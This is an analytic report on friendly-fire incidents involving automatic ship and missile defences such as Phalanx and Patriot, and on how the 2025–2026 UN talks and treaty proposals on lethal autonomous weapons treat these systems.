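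In the 1991 case, the crew of HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and gave a false missile warning. The battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips. The frigate Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which its crew had already set to engage automatically, selected the chaff as a target and fired. Some rounds hit Missouri but did only "superficial damage", according to the Navy statement quoted in TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

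The two exercise accidents had different causes. In 1989, by the usual account, El Paso's gun hit its target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of those rounds struck the bridge of Iwo Jima, which was behind the wreckage. In 1996 the A-6 was towing a target for Yugiri, whose gun hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected safely, and investigators blamed an officer for giving the order to fire too early. All three Phalanx cases happened at sea, which is supposed to be the easiest setting.

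In 2024, the crew of USS Gettysburg mistook returning friendly F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at two of them, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The aviators survived. The jets had appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". Problems with a data link and with the display of identification signals contributed to the mistake, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). For almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

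U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The Navy also spent $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). People made the decision to fire, but their equipment gave them faulty information.

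The best-known friendly-fire case of the 2026 Iran war may not involve a defensive system. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March, US time, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to Iranian drones, though AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that the American military had not publicly confirmed this. On 4 December the United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Abraham's *Iran war* (2026) cites preliminary findings that another American aircraft was responsible. If the later reports and these preliminary findings are right, neither case is evidence against automatic defences.

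### Are better training and identification enough?

Supporters can reply that these cases call for better equipment and training rather than a ban, and that people with full manual control also make terrible mistakes. Their best example is the American frigate Stark, which an Iraqi jet hit with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The crew had only just put the ship's Phalanx gun in standby, a mode in which it doesn't engage, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The captain said the crew was switching it from manual to automatic during the attack, as the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported. The gun might have saved those sailors if it had already been in automatic mode.

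Requiring human approval can also make a defence useless. After the second Patriot shooting in 2003, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every launch. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this procedure.

This is a strong reply to a ban but a weaker one to regulation, because armed forces have been slow to make the improvements that supporters recommend. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot's identification equipment had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a robust fix. It also recommended giving operators more control, while accepting that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

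After 2003 the Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but according to Hawley it didn't lengthen training substantially. He now doubts that even well-trained people can supervise such a system reliably, because they must stay alert through long uneventful periods and then judge correctly within seconds. If he is right, requiring a supervisor would achieve little unless the treaty also limited where crews may use automatic modes and against which targets.

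### What the cases can't measure

No public source gives a full count of how often these weapons have fired, in which mode and at what targets. Without one, nobody can calculate an error rate for Phalanx or show whether automatic fire is safer or more dangerous than manual fire. Even with a full count, comparing the two modes would require care, because crews tend to choose automatic modes when attacks are fastest and mistakes are most likely.

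The known cases are also a skewed sample. Most involve Western forces hitting their own side, so the victims' governments have both a motive to investigate and access to the evidence. Armed forces may not publish near misses, and Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot remains classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. A treaty that exempted these weapons from reporting as well as from prohibition would leave these gaps in the evidence.

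## How have treaty proposals and the UN talks treated these systems?

The best-known treaty proposals from campaigners and the Red Cross would keep Phalanx legal but put conditions on its use rather than exempt it. In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva agreed on a description of autonomous weapons that probably also covers Phalanx, but the description isn't binding and governments disagree about what it means.

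### What campaigners and the Red Cross propose

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, grouped Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome as "automatic weapons defense systems". It treated them as a step towards fully autonomous weapons, not as examples of them. It said they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they were stationary, defensive and aimed at munitions. Human Rights Watch worried more about supervision. It quoted the military analyst P. W. Singer, who wrote that a C-RAM operator has half a second to overrule the machine and that few would challenge its judgement.

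Human Rights Watch proposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including any weapon with supervision so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. A defensive system that gives its operator half a second to object may well fit that description, yet Human Rights Watch called only for further study of such systems.

Its later proposals avoid the difficulty. Since 2020 it has argued for a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets using sensor data. The treaty would ban those that target people or lack meaningful human control, and require armed forces to keep control over the rest. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the weapons as systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention", which fits Phalanx in automatic mode.

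The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and Article 36, a British disarmament group, both want a ban on targeting people and rules on human control for everything else. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) argues that the target profile could both define the weapons and be what the rules apply to. A treaty could then ban profiles that represent people and limit how armed forces use profiles that represent missiles. A ship's gun wouldn't need its own legal category, because the rules would depend on what makes it fire.

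The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) drafts a clause prohibiting autonomous weapons that react to "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Another clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC illustrates the second clause with a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. If the bus has returned to civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes, the weapon hits a civilian object. Targeting a missile carries much less of this risk.

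Under these clauses, Phalanx could lawfully fire at missiles and military aircraft, because an aircraft's target profile represents an object even when a pilot is inside. However, the second clause could restrict some newer uses. A navy's attack boat is a military objective by nature, but a fishing boat that fighters have borrowed, or a hobby drone that soldiers fly to spot targets, is arguably one only by use. Firing automatically at either of these might then be unlawful, even in self-defence. Governments that want automatic defences against cheap drones therefore have more reason to resist this clause than the ban on targeting people.

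Limiting a weapon to certain kinds of target also doesn't ensure that it identifies them correctly. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that a sensor has found one "rather than an ice-cream van". The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 thought they were firing at a missile, so such a limit would not have stopped them.

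### Mines and cluster munitions

States have already divided mines in the way the ICRC suggests dividing autonomous weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC's clause on autonomous weapons uses the same phrase. The treaty doesn't ban anti-vehicle mines, which the CCW regulates less strictly.

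The mine treaty also shows the problem with defining a weapon by its design. Some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires or sensitive fuses that a person can set off, and the treaty's members have long disagreed about whether the ban covers these mines. The ICRC's clause would avoid part of this argument because it applies to weapons "designed or used" in the prohibited way.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions excludes from its definition munitions that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, as long as each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Inspectors can check most of these features by examining the weapon.

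The convention also leaves out munitions "designed exclusively for an air defence role", which is a close precedent for exempting missile defences. Because of the word "exclusively", though, a similar clause for autonomous weapons might cover C-RAM, which fires only at incoming projectiles, but not the current shipboard Phalanx, which can also engage boats. Such a clause would also be harder to enforce than a rule based on the weight of a submunition, because a software update can give a gun new targets.

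### The dispute over "lethal"

The mandate of the UN expert group in Geneva covers "lethal" autonomous weapons, and some states think the word "lethal" already excludes weapons that fire at objects. At the group's March 2025 session, Russia and Singapore interpreted the word narrowly. Norway replied that, under their interpretation, the text would cover only anti-personnel systems. None of its rules would then apply to Phalanx, even without an exemption.

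The group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), leaned towards Norway's view. Under this draft, a lethal autonomous weapon still counted as one when used without killing anyone, "such as to damage or destroy objects". But another clause left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", without naming any. Under a third, states were to restrict the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC treats this as a limit to military objectives by nature, although the draft did not contain the words "by nature".

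In July 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft of the final report without that limit. The ICRC said that the limit's removal and the lack of any ban on anti-personnel systems "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of the text, though it still considered the draft good enough to start treaty negotiations.

The argument over scope resumed on 31 August, at the start of the group's last session. Governments were far apart, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), which is not an official record. Czechia asked the group not to automatically include missile defences, active protection systems and similar defensive weapons within the scope. It wanted the text to consider what people and machines each do in a particular operation, not just how a system is built.

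China wanted the definition to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It was concerned about equipment that marks targets or lights up a battlefield and might kill someone by accident. Its wording would have exempted defensive systems such as Phalanx, but arguably also offensive ones such as an attack drone designed to destroy tanks, even though the drone would probably kill the crews.

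The chair rejected the focus on design because armed forces often use weapons for purposes they were not designed for. He gave the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks in the Second World War. He proposed instead to describe the weapons as able to engage a target "with lethal force", and told delegates that he needed the phrase to get consensus.

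Panama asked whether the phrase "lethal force" would cover a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. Switzerland said that autonomous weapons raised concerns about attacks on objects as well as people, and asked what supporters of the phrase wanted to exclude. Brazil suggested "physical force" instead, and the United States said it could consider "force" alone. France, Australia and South Korea accepted "lethal force" because a separate clause would still cover uses that only damage objects.

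France also argued that leaving a system out of the description would create no legal void, since the law of armed conflict would still apply. This is correct, but that law already applies to every autonomous weapon, so France's point doesn't show that existing law is enough for Phalanx.

### Does the agreed text cover Phalanx?

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

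Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained how he understood these words. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that the test is a system's capability, not its design purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. He also explained an exclusion for attacks in which people choose the specific target or group of targets. It covers a group they have identified, such as a particular enemy formation, but not a general class of targets within which the machine chooses.

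On the chair's reading, the shipboard Phalanx is almost certainly an autonomous weapon. In automatic mode it finds, selects and fires at targets without an operator's intervention. It can kill people, as the accident aboard USS Iwo Jima showed in 1989, and being designed to stop missiles doesn't exempt it. The exclusion doesn't cover it either, because the crew sets speeds and headings that define a class of objects, and the missile it shoots down may not have been launched when the crew set them.

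The answer for other defences is less clear:

- **C-RAM** fires only at projectiles, so a government could argue that its engagements don't result in "loss of life". Critics could reply that stray rounds or fragments can kill people on the ground, and the words don't say that the person killed must be the target.
- **Iron Dome** may have an automatic mode that its crews don't always use. The description depends on what the machine can do, while the exclusion depends on what people do in a given attack, so it's unclear how to classify a battery when a soldier chooses each rocket to intercept.

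Czechia wanted to distinguish between setting criteria for targets and choosing a specific target, much as the chair did. This creates a difficulty for the Czech argument too, because a gun that fires at whatever meets the crew's criteria counts as autonomous under that distinction, even when it is defending a ship.

Another problem, according to Sari, is that the description may cover too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together, though the chair maintained that the meaning was the same. A modern air defence network may take data from one radar, process it elsewhere and fire from a third place, and the combination can change during a battle. Sari warns that equipment that isn't a weapon might count as part of one merely because it could contribute to an attack, and might then need a legal review.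 A radar that passes data to a Phalanx gun on another ship could raise this question.

No delegation challenged the chair's explanation when he invited comments, though silence in the last hours of a negotiation is weak evidence of agreement. Turkey, the only state to reply, said that the description did not prejudge future understandings and created no new legal obligations. It also put on record that another paragraph allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, a reading that would suit a navy that leaves Phalanx in automatic mode.

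This report would give navies no exemption for missile defence, but they would hardly need one, because it would place few restrictions on Phalanx even if Phalanx counted as an autonomous weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But pressure from states including Russia and the United States led to the removal of references to predictability, reliability and traceability, as well as to design and development. The chair did not list the ICRC's two additions among the main changes when he presented a revised draft on 3 September (United Nations, 2026).

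### The November 2026 Review Conference

Support for a binding treaty grew before the CCW's member states met in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By early September, Human Rights Watch put the figure at 70, a majority of the membership. At the conference, about 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International.

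The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to work on new rules for two more years, but states did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened overnight. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

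Løvold, who supports a treaty, considers this a defeat, while the conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement. For missile defence, the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more than the change of verb. The experts' report had kept at least the outline of the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The new mandate doesn't commit states to either tier, so it's unclear what rules these systems would be exempt from.

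Some observers and former military officials now suggest moving the talks out of the CCW, according to The News International. Supporters of the mine and cluster munition treaties moved their talks after CCW members failed to agree on bans, and the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, they would probably keep their automatic defences whatever its terms. The treaty's wording on missile defence would matter more to countries such as New Zealand, which supports a ban and has Phalanx on its frigates.
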